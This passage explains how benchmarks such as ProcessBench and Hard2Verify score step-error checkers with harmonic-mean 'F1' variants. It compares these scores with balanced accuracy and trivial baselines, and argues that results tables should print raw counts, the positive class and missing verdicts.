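*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name F1 for yet another measure. The benchmark has 3,400 step-by-step solutions to math problems, and a checker must identify the earliest wrong step or answer that there is none. On solutions with errors, the checker gets credit only if it identifies that exact step. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, and precision is not used to calculate it.

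A checker that always answers "no error" is right on every correct solution and on none of the others, so its score is zero. A checker that always names the same step fails on every correct solution and also scores zero. These are results for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, where 75.9% of the solutions contain an error:

| Checker | Right on solutions with errors | Right on correct solutions | ProcessBench's F1 | Plain average |
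|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9% | 98.3% | 1.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4% | 83.3% |

The score exposes both near-constant checkers, but it doesn't show which one nearly always accepts and which nearly always objects. It also isn't comparable to an ordinary F1. If the task were only to say whether a solution contains an error, a checker that always said yes would have an ordinary F1 of 86.3% on this set, above o1-mini's score of 82.4%.

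Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, use the same formula but call it Balanced F1, which is less likely to mislead. They print balanced accuracy beside it, and together the two numbers give away both underlying rates. If B is balanced accuracy and H is the harmonic mean, the rates are

**B ± √(B(B − H)).**

GPT-4.1 judged single steps with B = 56.2% and H = 24.7%, so its two rates were about 98% and 14%. B and H don't show which rate is which, but Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers accepted nearly every step, so GPT-4.1 presumably caught about 14% of the wrong ones. When Llama-3.3-70B had to locate the first error, B was 49.4% and H was only 2.5%, which gives rates of about 98% and 1%.

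The harmonic mean doesn't depend on prevalence, but it has no constant baseline. In a yes/no task, flagging a random share q of the items scores 2q(1 − q), which is 50% for a coin toss and zero for always giving the same answer. Like balanced accuracy, it can also stay high when errors are rare and most flags are wrong. The checker that discriminates well scores 90% at every prevalence, including 5%, where two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

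### What a results table must print

All of these metrics come from the same four counts, so a paper that prints the counts spares its readers the choice. For the checker that discriminates well, tested on 1,000 claims, a sufficient table would be:

| Positive = unsupported; unit = claim | TP | FN | FP | TN | No verdict | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 50% |
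| Never flag | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Checker | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 | 0 | 47.4% | 90% |

A report has to state which class is positive because F1 and precision change if a reader assumes the other one. Readers can calculate the trivial baselines from the counts, but including them saves readers from having to remember a formula for each metric. Even one baseline can let readers work out a missing number. *BioPRM* (2026), which looks for errors in the steps of laboratory protocols, states that always answering "correct" would be right on 88.53% of steps. Errors therefore make up 11.47% of steps, and flagging every step would give an F1 of 20.6%.

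Counts also show how much data a percentage is based on, and Powers notes that ratios alone don't show this. The 90% recall above was measured on 50 unsupported claims, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 79% to 96%.

The column for missing verdicts matters because crashes and unreadable answers can look like bad judgment. *VerifierBench* counts these cases in the denominator but gives no credit for them. A constant answer normally scores zero on its scale, but a verifier that always accepts and crashes on a tenth of the cases in each class would score −10. Without the crash count, a reader might think the verifier tended to give the opposite of the right answer.

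A paper that averages scores over datasets or prompts should report the counts for each one, because readers can't recover them from the average. Checking a paper's arithmetic also requires knowing how it averaged its scores. Baygin and colleagues used mlscorecheck, a program that tests whether published scores could come from the stated class sizes. It reported valid scores as inconsistent when they were averages over several test splits and it treated them as scores from a single test set.
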